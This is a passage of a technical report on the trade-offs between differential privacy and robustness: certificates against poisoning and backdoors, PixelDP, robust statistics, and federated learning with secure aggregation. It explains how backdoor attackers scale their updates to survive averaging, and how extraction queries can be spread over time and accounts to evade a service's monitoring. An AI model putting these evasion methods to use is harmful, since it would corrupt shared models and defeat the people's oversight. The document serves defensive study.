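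Public images used for pretraining also have to resemble the private ones. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, pretrained a network on CIFAR-10 images and then fine-tuned it with DP on rotated ones. The network's clean accuracy was 91% with no rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. A network pretrained on holiday photographs may likewise be a poor starting point for fine-tuning on close-ups of skin.

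### A bound for two-layer networks

Xu and Chen also proved a limit on how badly a privately trained network can do under attack. With high probability, its average loss on attacked test inputs is at most a bound on its loss on unaltered inputs, plus an extra term of this size:

constant · [ TC/m + √(Td) · s/m + √d · s₀ ] · r · d^(1 − 1/p)

Here T is the number of training steps, m the number of filters (pattern detectors) for each class, and d the number of values in each half of the input. The noise in each update has standard deviation s, and the initial weights have standard deviation s₀. The attacker's limit r is measured in the ℓp norm, so the last factor is d for an ℓ∞ attack.

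The possible damage grows with the size of the attack, the length of training, the clipping norm and the noise. For a fixed ε, the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of steps, so its contribution to this damage grows in proportion to the number of steps. As in the MNIST example, noise makes the weights larger in directions that don't help classification, and the attacker exploits those directions.

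The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The network has one trainable layer, whose filters output zero instead of negative values, and a fixed output layer.
- Each input has two halves. One contains a feature that identifies the class, and the other contains random noise. The features are at right angles to each other and to the noise.
- The features are much larger than the noise in the inputs, which is at least as large as the training noise.
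- Each batch is at least a fixed fraction of the dataset, the inputs have enough dimensions, and the step size is small.
- The loss on every test example stays above some positive constant, so the model is never perfect.

This is an upper bound, so a higher value allows more damage but doesn't prove that it happens. Xu and Chen give no matching lower bound for attacked inputs, so the theorem doesn't show that private models are always easier to fool than ordinary ones. A smaller clipping norm C shrinks the extra term but raises the bound on the ordinary loss, because the network learns the features more slowly.

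The experiments with real images used ε = 3 and PGD with r = 4/255. The private MNIST model had an accuracy of 97% on clean images and 95% under attack, while the CIFAR-10 model fell from 58% to 3%. The results don't include models trained without differential privacy, so we can't tell how much of the fall is due to privacy. Another test added wide borders to the MNIST images and shrank them back to their original size, which made the digits much smaller. With the widest border, accuracy was still 86% on clean images but only 1% under attack. The hospital should therefore check images in which the mole fills only a small part of the frame.

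### Adversarial training with per-record gradients

Developers who want both privacy and robustness can combine DP-SGD with adversarial training or with random changes to the training images. DP-SGD already computes a separate gradient for every record, so training on several altered copies of each one takes a lot of computation. With four copies of each image plus the original, a batch of 256 records requires gradients for 1,280 images. Adversarial copies require even more computation because each one takes several PGD steps to make.

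Using several copies of a patient's picture can also make the privacy accounting wrong. If the program clips each of the five pictures separately, removing one patient can change the sum by 5C instead of C. Noise that gives ε = 1 for each picture may then give only ε = 5 for the patient. The developer could restore the original guarantee by adding five times as much noise, but this would reduce both accuracy and robustness.

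Standard adversarial training avoids the accounting problem because it replaces each picture with a single altered version. In *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022) combined this training with differential privacy and derived bounds on how fast a simple linear classifier learns when a clear gap separates its two classes. Adversarial training slows learning more when r is large compared with the gap, and privacy slows it more when the data have many dimensions. The two effects add up almost independently. With enough training steps, the difference between the loss on attacked and unaltered training data shrinks towards zero, but this takes longer in private training with many dimensions. Hayes and colleagues don't claim that their bounds are tight.

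On MNIST, the ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 99.0%. Adversarial training alone gave 99.2%, differentially private training alone gave 96.1%, and the two together gave 94.4%. Differential privacy therefore lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 percentage points in ordinary training and 4.8 points in adversarial training. Adversarial training also made the private models more robust, but by slightly less than it did the non-private models. This difference was larger on CIFAR-10.

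Wu and colleagues found a simple way to use several copies without weakening the guarantee:

1. For each record, make a few copies and add Gaussian noise to their pixels.
2. Compute the gradients for the original and its copies, and average them.
3. Clip this average to length C.
4. Add up the clipped averages, add noise and update the weights as in DP-SGD.
5. After training, classify new inputs by randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy versions of the input.

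Each record contributes one clipped gradient, however many copies it has, so removing a record changes the sum of gradients by at most C and the calculation of ε stays the same. This also holds for adversarial copies, as long as each copy depends only on its own record and the current weights. Smoothing doesn't use the training data again, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

| Training | Data | ε | Clean accuracy | Robustness |
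|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues: DP with adversarial training | MNIST | 3.8 | 94.4% | Published only as curves |
| Bu and Zhang: DP with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 90.5% | 75.6% under PGD, r = 4/255 |
| Bu and Zhang: adversarial training only | CIFAR-10 | No guarantee | 93.4% | 83.1% under PGD, r = 4/255 |
| Wu and colleagues: DP only | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 89.7% | 3.3% certified, ℓ2 radius 0.25 |
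| Wu and colleagues: DP with noisy copies | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 87.6% | 41.8% certified, ℓ2 radius 0.25 |
| Wu and colleagues: DP with noisy copies | MNIST | 3 | 98.1% | 95.7% certified, ℓ2 radius 0.25 |

Bu and Zhang counted the images still classified correctly under one attack, while Wu and colleagues' figures come with a proof, so the two sets of figures can't be ranked together. All the CIFAR-10 models in the table started from pretrained networks. The certified radius is small, equal to changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.2 brightness levels out of 255.

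On CIFAR-10, training on noisy copies raises certified accuracy from 3.3% to 41.8% and lowers clean accuracy by about two points. A non-private model reached only 9.5%, but it was trained without noisy copies, so the comparison doesn't show that privacy improves robustness. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 10%. The clean accuracy figures are for the model without smoothing, but a buyer needs the accuracy of the smoothed classifier, because that is the one with the certificate.

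The method solves the accounting problem but only reduces the computation required. Wu and colleagues found that extra copies hardly changed certified accuracy, so they recommend using as few as possible. Adversarial copies did no better overall than copies with random noise, which take much less computation to make.

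## Where privacy and robustness support each other

Differential privacy (DP) and robustness both require that a small change has a small effect. The change is to one training record in DP and to the input in a robust classifier. Researchers have used this similarity to turn privacy guarantees into robustness guarantees, and sometimes the reverse.

Hsu and colleagues nevertheless describe the relationship as unresolved, because other studies found that private training can weaken robustness and that adversarial training can weaken privacy. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies consider attackers who change different things.

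| Result | What changes | What the result limits | Does it protect training records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group privacy | A few training records | The probability of any behaviour of the trained model | Yes |
| DP applied to pixels | The pixels of one input | The model's average scores for that input | No |
| Private versions of robust statistics | Part of a sample | The published estimate | Yes |

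### From one record to several

A poisoner usually plants more than one record. Start with the clean dataset D₀ and add the poisoned records one at a time, until the k-th addition gives D_k. If δ is zero, each addition multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so k additions multiply it by at most e^(kε):

Pr[M(D_k) in S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) in S]

This property is called group privacy. Suppose ε = 0.5 and a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of mislabelling a particular melanoma.

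| Poisoned records | Largest factor | Highest possible chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 12.2 | 12% |
| 9 | 90.0 | 90% |
| 10 | 148.4 | No limit |

For ten or more records, the formula gives a bound above 100%, which rules nothing out. If δ is not zero, it also grows with the number of records, reaching 137 times its original value for nine records and ε = 0.5.

The bound holds for any planted records and any input, including a picture with a hidden trigger, so the hospital doesn't need to know the trigger. If a supplier replaces a genuine record with a poisoned one, the hospital needs to count that as two changes, a removal and an addition.

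The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned pictures grows. The hospital's security requirement lets a supplier of 1% of the training pictures raise the share of missed marked melanomas by at most 2 percentage points. Suppose the supplier adds 50 pictures and a clean model misses 10% of marked melanomas. Group privacy guarantees that the poisoned model misses at most 12% only if e^(50ε) is at most 1.2, which requires ε below 0.004. An ε of 1 would satisfy the hospital's privacy requirement but give no useful bound on the damage this supplier could do. The real damage may be far below the bound, so the hospital still has to run the poisoning test.

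### Certificates against backdoors

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) traces poisoning certificates based on differential privacy to 2019, when Ma and colleagues derived one for a private model's overall accuracy. Later work certified individual predictions.

To certify a prediction, the developer trains many private models on the same data, each with fresh noise, and takes a vote of their predictions. Suppose ε = 0.5, there are two classes, and each training run has at most a 5% chance of producing a model that mislabels the picture. Four poisoned records can raise this chance to at most 37%, so the correct label still wins the vote. Five could raise it to 61%, which would let the wrong label win, so the certificate covers only four records.

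A backdoor attacker changes the training data and also adds a mark to the test image. Group privacy compares a clean and a poisoned model on the same marked image, so it doesn't help if the mark alone would make the clean model misclassify the image. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers both changes with one certificate by combining randomised training with noise on the test image. It also replaces the single pair of ε and δ with a privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε.

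The full profile can certify a prediction against many more added or removed records than simple group privacy can. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, DP-SGD used a noise multiplier of 3, an average batch of 128 from 50,000 images, and eight passes through the data. These settings give an ε of about 0.15 for one record, with δ at one in 100,000. If 90% of the trained models agree on a label, simple group privacy certifies it against 10 added or removed records, and the full profile against about 26. (The 10 and 26 are calculated from the paper's settings and a Gaussian approximation it describes; the paper publishes its certified accuracies as curves.) Those 26 records are about 0.05% of the training set, while a supplier of 1% would control 500.

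The paper also corrects a 2023 analysis by Liu and colleagues. Changing k records can shift DP-SGD's sum of clipped gradients by up to k times the clipping norm, but the earlier analysis allowed for a shift of only one clipping norm, so its certificates overstated robustness.

Deep Partition Aggregation, another way to randomise training, splits the data into separate parts and trains one model on each, so a poisoned record can affect only one model's vote. The 2026 paper proves how this method combines with Gaussian noise added to the test image. The next table applies the paper's formula to 100 models, two classes and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, assuming the correct label gets 90% of the votes.

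| Poisoned records | Largest certified change to the test image (ℓ2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 40 | None |

The certificate can cover a larger trigger or more planted records, but not both. Certification also lowers accuracy, because each model is trained on only 1% of the data.

Partitioning does not make the models private, even though the proof uses the mathematics of DP. A program that picks one of the 100 parts at random and publishes it in full satisfies the DP inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1%. Losing 1% is harmless in a vote, but a δ of 1% can mean a 1% chance that a patient's whole record becomes public. The actual ensemble is worse for privacy because it uses all 100 models, and each may have memorized its part.

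Voting can weaken privacy even when every model is trained with DP-SGD. If 100 models each have an ε of 0.5 and all of them influence the published answers, adding their ε values gives a total of 50. More precise accounting gives a lower total, but still far more than 0.5. A hospital that wants both privacy and robustness guarantees has to calculate the privacy budget for the whole ensemble and pay to train all the models.

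Rose and Oprea's framework sets separate limits on the number of corrupted training examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. It trains on random samples of the data with added noise, and bounds how far an attack can shift the distribution of the results. It can certify a model against a supplier who slightly retouches several pictures, whereas simple group privacy treats those edits the same as replacing the pictures entirely. The attacker in their framework may replace examples but not insert or delete them, while the DP-SGD certificates count insertions and deletions, so a certificate for ten records can mean different things in the two papers.

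### Applying the inequality to pixels

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, moved the DP inequality from training to prediction. They treated a single image as the dataset and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image or to an early layer of the network. Choose enough noise that any change of size r or less satisfies the DP inequality with the chosen ε and δ.
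2. Run the network many times with fresh noise and average its score for each class.
3. Certify the prediction if the top class's average score is greater than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, plus (1 + e^ε)δ.

The factor is e^(2ε) because an attack can divide the top score by e^ε and multiply the runner-up's score by e^ε. With two classes, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the top score must exceed 90.3%. For the same noise, halving the size of the attack halves ε, so the top score needs to exceed only 76.7%. This is the same scaling as in group privacy, but with the size of the change in place of the number of records.

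The derivation is valid but loose. With these values, protecting against r = 0.1 takes noise with a standard deviation of about 0.25 when the noise is added directly to the pixels. For the same noise and a top score of 90.3%, the later formula for randomized smoothing certifies a radius of 0.33.

PixelDP was still an important advance because it worked with large networks. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues put the noise in a small network in front of an existing classifier, so they didn't have to retrain the classifier from scratch. More noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images:

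| Attack size r used to set the noise | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.5% | 95.5% |
| 0.1 | 68.3% | 87.0% |
| 0.3 | 57.7% | 70.9% |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 44.3% |

The ImageNet model built for r = 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.09. This limit is very small, and changing every pixel value by 0.04 brightness levels out of 255 would reach it. Certifying a prediction typically took 300 runs of the network, which increased the time per prediction on CIFAR-10 from 0.01 to 0.42 seconds.

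PixelDP's ε describes the effect of pixels in a submitted image, and Lecuyer and colleagues state that their training algorithm does not give DP for the training data. A PixelDP mole classifier could therefore have memorized every patient's picture, and an employer could submit an applicant's photograph and run a membership inference attack on the averaged scores. A supplier who advertises a "differentially private" classifier should say whether the guarantee covers the training data or the pixels of submitted images.

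### Robust statistics and the median

Statisticians call an estimate robust if it stays accurate when part of the sample is wrong. Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei connected this idea to privacy in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (2009), and the median illustrates why the two are related.

Suppose a hospital has measured the diameters of 1,001 moles. The median is the 501st value in order of size, here 4.0 mm. One entry mistyped as 10,000 mm would raise the mean by about 10 mm, but it can move the median by only one place. Ten wrong entries can move it by at most ten places, so if the 491st value is 3.9 mm and the 511th is 4.1 mm, the median stays between them.

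However, the median is not private, because it is one patient's exact measurement. Adding noise would hide it, but DP has to hold for every possible dataset, including unusual ones. If 501 moles measured 0 mm and 500 measured 20 mm, changing one record could move the median from 0 to 20. Noise large enough to hide that jump would make the result useless for ordinary data too.

Dwork and Lei's solution was to test the dataset first. The algorithm proposes a limit on how far one record can move the estimate, such as 0.1 mm. It then counts how many records would have to change before that limit failed, and adds noise to the count. If the noisy count is high enough, the algorithm publishes the median with noise scaled to 0.1 mm. Otherwise it publishes nothing. On ordinary data, a robust estimate usually passes because many records would have to change before it became unstable.

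Later researchers found general conversions from robust estimators to private ones. In simplified form, one of them works like this:

1. List the possible answers in a range fixed in advance, for example every 0.1 mm from 0 to 30 mm.
2. For each answer t, find the smallest number of records, s(t), that would have to change for the robust estimator to return t.
3. Pick an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε·s(t)/2).

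Changing one record changes each s(t) by at most 1, so each weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of the weights also changes by at most this factor, so the probability of each answer changes by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, an answer that requires ten changes has less than 1% of the weight of the true median. Because the median is robust, answers that require few changes are close to it, so the private answer is usually accurate.

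*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) shows how to convert robust estimators into private ones for estimates with many dimensions, including means and covariances. For many of these problems, the conversion achieves the best possible trade-offs between accuracy, privacy and sample size. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Hilal Asi, Jonathan Ullman and Lydia Zakynthinou, 2023) shows how to convert any robust estimator into one that satisfies DP with δ = 0. For estimates with few dimensions, it finds that the best private estimator has essentially the same error as the best estimator that tolerates about 1/ε corrupted records.

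In the other direction, Kristian Georgiev and Samuel Hopkins proved in *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) that a private estimator that is accurate with very high probability stays accurate when some of its data are corrupt. This follows from group privacy, which limits how much changing several records can raise the chance of a bad answer. Suppose ε = 0.5 and the estimator has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer on clean data. Ten poisoned records can raise this to at most 0.015%. Fifty can multiply it by as much as 72 billion, so the chance on clean data would have to be about one in ten trillion to guarantee that it stays below 1%.

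Converting a robust estimator into a private one takes extra work, for two reasons given in *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021). Robustness guarantees assume that the uncorrupted data follow a reasonable distribution, while DP must hold for any data. A private estimator must also hide the effect of ordinary records, whereas a robust one only has to resist outliers.

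A recent extension covers estimates about the people in the sample instead of the population they came from. For example, a hospital might want the average mole size of its own patients. Without privacy requirements or corrupted data, it could calculate this average exactly, so any error in the private answer comes from protecting privacy or guarding against corruption. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) reports that the conversion of Hopkins and colleagues still works in this setting, provided that the robust estimator targets the uncorrupted sample itself.

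### Why deep networks still show conflicts

The theorems about estimation concern corrupted training data, while most of the measured conflicts between privacy and robustness concern changes to the input after training. A guarantee against one kind of change does not imply a guarantee against the other. For example, a training program that ignores its data and always returns the same classifier is perfectly private (ε = 0) and immune to data poisoning, but the classifier's answer might still flip whenever any pixel changes by one brightness level.

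The studies that found DP-SGD models easier to fool therefore don't contradict group privacy, because the bound on poisoned records still holds for those models. The leakage from adversarial training doesn't contradict the conversion theorems either, because a model that depends more on individual training records is not robust in the statistical sense.

The conversions also require too much computation to use on deep networks. For the median, finding s(t) takes little more than sorting the data. For a mole classifier with 25 million weights, the program would have to consider every possible setting of the weights and find the fewest records that must change for training to produce that setting. Even with only ten possible values per weight, there are 10^25,000,000 settings. Hopkins and colleagues have conversions that are practical, in the sense of running in polynomial time, only for some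 special cases, such as estimating the mean and covariance of normally distributed data. The theorems also require an estimator with a proven limit on its error when data are corrupted, and no such proof exists for ordinary neural network training.

DP-SGD avoids the search by always adding noise, even when the result would have been stable without it. This makes private training feasible for deep networks, but large noise makes them somewhat less robust.

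## When privacy protection hides attacks from the defender

Defenders detect attacks by looking at data that privacy protection conceals, such as the updates participants contribute to a model or the prompts users send to a service. Better training methods alone can't remove this conflict because it does not depend on how models learn. It is clearest in federated learning.

Suppose several hospitals train a mole classifier together. In each round, every hospital computes an update on its own pictures, and the server averages the updates. The pictures never leave the hospitals, but the updates can reveal something about them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. In common designs, some weights belong to a single word, and their gradient is zero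 unless the user has typed that word, so anyone who sees the update can tell which words the user typed recently. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, which is all the server needs.

### Secure aggregation with three hospitals

Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. The table shows this for a single weight. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 123 becomes 23 and −6 becomes 94.

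| Hospital | True update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +40 (with B), +71 (with C) | 23 |
| B | 9 | −40 (with A), +25 (with C) | 94 |
| C | 14 | −71 (with A), −25 (with B) | 18 |
| Sum | 35 | 0 | 135, which becomes 35 |

The server learns that the updates add up to 35, but each message on its own looks like a random number. A real update has a value for every weight, so each pair of clients agrees on a short secret seed and generates all its masks from that.

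If C's connection fails, the masks it shared with A and B no longer cancel, and the server gets 17 instead of 21. To prepare for this, the hospitals give each other encrypted pieces of their secrets, so the server can reconstruct a missing participant's masks. But if C's message was only late, the server could remove the masks from it and read the 14. Each hospital therefore also adds a private mask. For any one hospital, the others help the server remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both.

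The protocol still works if up to a third of the participants drop out. With 1,024 participants and about a million values each, it requires 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates openly. Reconstructing masks takes the server a lot of work when there are many participants, which *LightSecAgg* (2021) calls a major bottleneck.

Now suppose someone at hospital C wants to sabotage the model and submits 60 instead of 14. C's message becomes 64, and the server gets a sum of 81. It can't tell who caused the increase, or whether anyone cheated. Updates of 12, 9 and 60 have the same sum as 60, 9 and 12, or as three honest updates of 27. For every such combination, some set of masks would have produced the messages the server received. All these combinations fit the messages equally well, so no analysis of the messages can single out C.

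Bonawitz and colleagues assumed that all users follow the protocol honestly. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol can keep updates confidential even if an attacker controls a third of the devices and sees everything on the server. The protocol protects honest participants' data but does not check what dishonest participants contribute.

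*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration of how much damage a malicious participant can do. Its method, model replacement, scales up the malicious update so that it survives averaging. If the server averages 100 updates and the honest ones are small, a participant who multiplies the desired change by 100 gets nearly all of it into the model. The backdoors make an image classifier give a chosen label to pictures with certain features, or a word predictor complete certain sentences with a chosen word. Model replacement worked far better than poisoning the training data alone. The server could easily spot an update 100 times the normal size if it saw each update separately, but secure aggregation prevents this.

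### Robust averaging

A server that can see the individual updates can replace the mean with an average that resists outliers. Suppose five hospitals submit 9, 11, 12, 14 and 60 for one weight. The mean is 21.2. The median is 12, and the trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values, is 12.3. *ByzSFL* (2025) describes another rule, Krum, which uses the squared distances between updates to favour one that lies close to many others.

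None of these rules can work from the sum alone. Cryptographic methods can compute a median on hidden values. However, they are efficient for averages and often require much more computation for medians and nearest neighbours, according to *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025).

Robust averaging has limits even when the server can see every update. It depends on honest updates resembling one another, which they may not do if participants have very different data. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Li, Ngai and Voigt on CIFAR-10 in which a quarter of the participants were malicious. The server used centered clipping, which limits how far any update can pull the average away from a reference point.

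| Attack | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, very uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| False labels | 69.8% | 52.4% |
| Harmful updates kept within the normal range | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Reversed updates | 10.0% | 10.0% |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing among ten classes. The comparison includes no results without an attack, so part of the loss in the last column may come from the uneven data alone. Among the hospitals, a clinic whose patients mostly have dark skin may send updates that look like outliers, and a robust average could then discard the contribution that the model needs most.

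Published tests give little idea of how a defence would perform in another system. Dang and colleagues cite a second study of centered clipping, but its results can't be compared directly with those in the table because it used less uneven data, varied the number of attackers and reported error instead of accuracy. The survey finds the same problem across the field. Researchers divide the data differently, test with different shares of attackers and use different metrics, and they often measure privacy leakage in simplified set-ups. The survey recommends testing at several levels of unevenness and publishing the data split, the random seeds and the accuracy for each participant. A hospital group should also run its poisoning tests with secure aggregation switched on, because in the real system it would hide individual updates from any detector that relies on them.

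### Checking updates without reading them

Several methods give the server some information about each update while hiding the rest. *EIFFeL* (2021) aims to ensure that nobody learns more about an honest participant's update than the final sum reveals, and that every update passes a public validity test.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a participant convince the server that a value meets a condition without revealing the value. If the condition is that an update lies between −20 and 20, hospital C can't produce a valid proof for 60, though it can still submit 20 in every round. The proof limits how much each attacker can change the model, but it does not show that the update came from honest training on real pictures.

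These proofs take computation and bandwidth. In *RoFL* (2021), with updates of 262,000 values, the server needed 19 to 20 seconds per participant to check the proofs and add up the updates. At that rate, it would need more than five hours per round to handle 1,000 participants one after another. Each participant sent 75 megabytes to prove a limit on the ℓ2 norm, 72 times as much as the update alone. According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), practical systems keep the work manageable by proving only simple statements.

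*PRECAD* (2021) splits every update into two random-looking parts, one for each of two servers, which together check that the participant limited the update's length. The updates stay secret only as long as the servers don't pool their parts. *Armadillo* (2025) needs only one server and uses proofs that each encrypted update stays within a size limit. *SLVR* (2025) goes further and measures how each hidden update would change the model's accuracy on other participants' data. A good backdoor might pass this check too, because it leaves accuracy on ordinary data unchanged.

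A limit on each participant also fails if one attacker can register as 100 participants. The server can require proof of identity, but *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) warns that the usual approach reveals who took part in each round, which would matter if, for example, only patients with a certain disease took part. The paper suggests group signatures, which show that a message comes from some authorised member and can expose repeated submissions without naming the sender.

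The server can divide participants into random groups and see one sum per group. *SAFELearning* (2021) uses random grouping with partial disclosure to make backdoors detectable under secure aggregation. Suppose 1,000 participants form 50 groups of 20, and the server takes the median of the group sums. With 20 attackers, about 17 groups contain at least one, so most sums are still clean. With 50 attackers, about 32 groups do, and the median is no longer safe. Smaller groups would keep a larger share of the sums clean, but they would further weaken privacy, since each participant already hides among only 20 people instead of 1,000. When the server rejects a suspicious group, it also loses the work of the honest participants in it.

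A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Participants first check a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the program running there. They then send their encrypted updates to the program, which decrypts them, computes the median and releases only the result. Almost any robust rule can run this way at or near normal speed, but participants have to trust the manufacturer. Dang and colleagues list limited memory and side channels (indirect clues, such as how long a computation takes) as weaknesses. They consider trusted hardware and heavy cryptography more realistic for a few identifiable institutions, such as hospitals, than for millions of phones.

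### Noise that hides an attacker

The hospitals may also want differential privacy (DP) to limit what the finished model reveals. If they trust the server, it can add noise after averaging the updates. Otherwise, each hospital has to add noise to its update before sending it, which makes honest updates differ even when the underlying data are similar.

In a large model, this noise can be much bigger than the update. Suppose a network has 25.6 million weights, each hospital clips its update to a length of 1, and the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of only 0.001. The noise vector has a length of about 5, because its length grows with the square root of the number of weights. An attacker can submit a harmful change several times as long as any honest update without its size standing out.

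Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) analyzed how DP noise affects robust averaging in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*. ("Byzantine" participants may send anything.) The known proofs for rules such as Krum and the median require the spread of honest updates to be less than a fixed multiple of the length of the true gradient, and DP noise increases that spread. To compensate, either each participant's batch size has to grow in proportion to the square root of the number of weights, or, for some rules, the share of attackers has to shrink as the model grows. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, they calculated that each participant would need batches of more than 5,000 examples.

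This result assumes that:

- the server follows the protocol but tries to learn about the data;
- every honest participant draws examples from the same distribution and adds its own noise, with ε and δ below 1 in each step;
- gradients have a limited length;
- the server judges updates only by comparing them with other updates, past or present.

The team also trained a model with just 69 weights to recognise phishing websites. Five of the 11 participants were malicious. With batches of 50, the model tolerated noise or attackers alone but did noticeably worse with both. With batches of 500, it tolerated both together. The authors describe the conflict as a practical difficulty, not a strict impossibility.

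The condition on the spread is sufficient for robustness, but a rule may work without meeting it, so the proof also leaves open whether a better rule exists. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the 2021 paper, calls the condition restrictive.

### The three-way limit

The 2023 paper asks how small the error can be under any algorithm that satisfies both requirements. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at least

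d/(ε²nm²) + f/(nε²m²) + fG²/n

Here n is the number of participants, f the number of attackers among them, m the number of records each participant holds, and d the number of weights. G measures how much the honest participants' data differ. The first term comes from privacy alone. The last comes from robustness alone. It arises because nobody can be sure whether an unusual participant is malicious or just has unusual data. The middle term is added when a system has both privacy and robustness. More records per participant reduce the first two terms but not the last.

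The middle term is f/d times the first. With ten attackers and a million weights, it adds only a thousandth of a percent to the error from privacy, so the conflict between privacy and robustness can be very small. The averaging rule determines whether an algorithm gets close to this limit. For the median, the known guarantee has an extra factor of d in the middle term, which would make that term ten times the error from privacy in this example. The paper's own rule matches the limit, apart from a logarithmic factor, for smooth, strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum. The rule examines every possible set of honest participants, which is impractical with 100 participants and ten attackers because there are about 17 trillion such sets.

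Allouah and colleagues prove the lower bound only for estimating an average, with fewer than half the participants malicious and a server that follows the protocol but may try to infer private data. Everything a participant sends must protect each of its records. They also assume a very strict privacy budget. With 100 participants holding 1,000 records each, ε must be below about 0.007. They note that another proof would remove this condition but give a somewhat weaker bound. If the participants trust the server, the bound does not apply, and privacy and robustness can support each other, as in the estimation theorems by Hopkins and others.

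Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan proposed a compromise in 2025, an algorithm called CafCor. Each pair of participants shares a secret seed, as in secure aggregation, and uses it to generate noise that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each participant also adds a little independent noise that does not cancel. The server sees every noisy update separately, so it can still apply a robust rule. The rule finds the direction in which the updates vary most and repeatedly reduces the weight of those that contribute most to that variation. This takes far less computation than checking every set of participants.

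For 100 participants, the formulas give these relative errors, again without constants and logarithms:

| Who adds the noise | Whom participants must trust | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| The server, no attackers | The server | 1 |
| Participants with shared seeds, 5 attackers | The other honest participants, to keep their seeds secret | 6 |
| Each participant separately, no attackers | Nobody | 100 |

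The middle figure holds even if all five attackers give their seeds to the server. It would rise to 500 if the trimmed mean replaced the new rule. The analysis assumes a strongly convex loss, gradients of limited length, fairly similar data, at least as many weights as participants, and a known upper limit on the number of attackers.

In experiments with 100 participants, five of them malicious, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST when the attackers did not share their seeds with the server. Training with a trusted server and no attackers was equally accurate. When the attackers did share their seeds, CafCor's accuracy on MNIST fell by 8%. Training with separate noise had trouble getting above 30%.

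However, the privacy guarantee in these experiments was weak. It covered all of a participant's data, but ε was 27.8 on MNIST and 39.6 on Fashion-MNIST. Even the smaller value allows one participant's data to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about a trillion. The results show that shared noise can recover most of the accuracy lost to separate noise, but they don't show that it would do so at an ε low enough to give participants meaningful protection.

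### Monitoring a deployed service

The same conflict continues after training. Suppose a company offers the hospital's classifier and its letter-reading assistant over the internet. To detect model extraction or prompt injection, the company wants to record who sent which request and what the model answered. Those records contain patients' photographs and letters. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary. Business customers may also insist on a contract that bars the provider from storing prompts or answers.

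Some attacks are visible only over a long period. An attacker who needs 50,000 answers to copy a model could send 200 requests a day for 250 days. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days never holds more than 6,000 of these requests, or 12%, at once. If the attacker also divides the requests among 100 accounts, each account sends only two a day. To find the pattern, the provider would have to compare the content of requests across accounts, which a no-retention contract is meant to prevent.

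Without logs, a provider can still run an automatic filter on each request and keep only a count of alarms per account. Suppose ten of a million daily requests are attacks, and the filter catches nine of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Only nine of its roughly 1,009 alarms are real. Nobody can review the deleted requests to find those nine, so the provider has to block about 1,000 legitimate requests a day or let the attacks through. It also can't search old traffic when researchers discover a new attack, or tell a hospital which letters an attacker obtained.

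Keeping everything is also risky, because a thief who breaks into the log server gets the patients' data without attacking the model. One compromise is to store only flagged requests, keep them for a short time, and record which employees open them. Another is for the hospital to keep the logs on its own servers. The hospital can then investigate attacks on its assistant, but it can't see an attack spread over many customers, and this arrangement is useless if the customer is the attacker.

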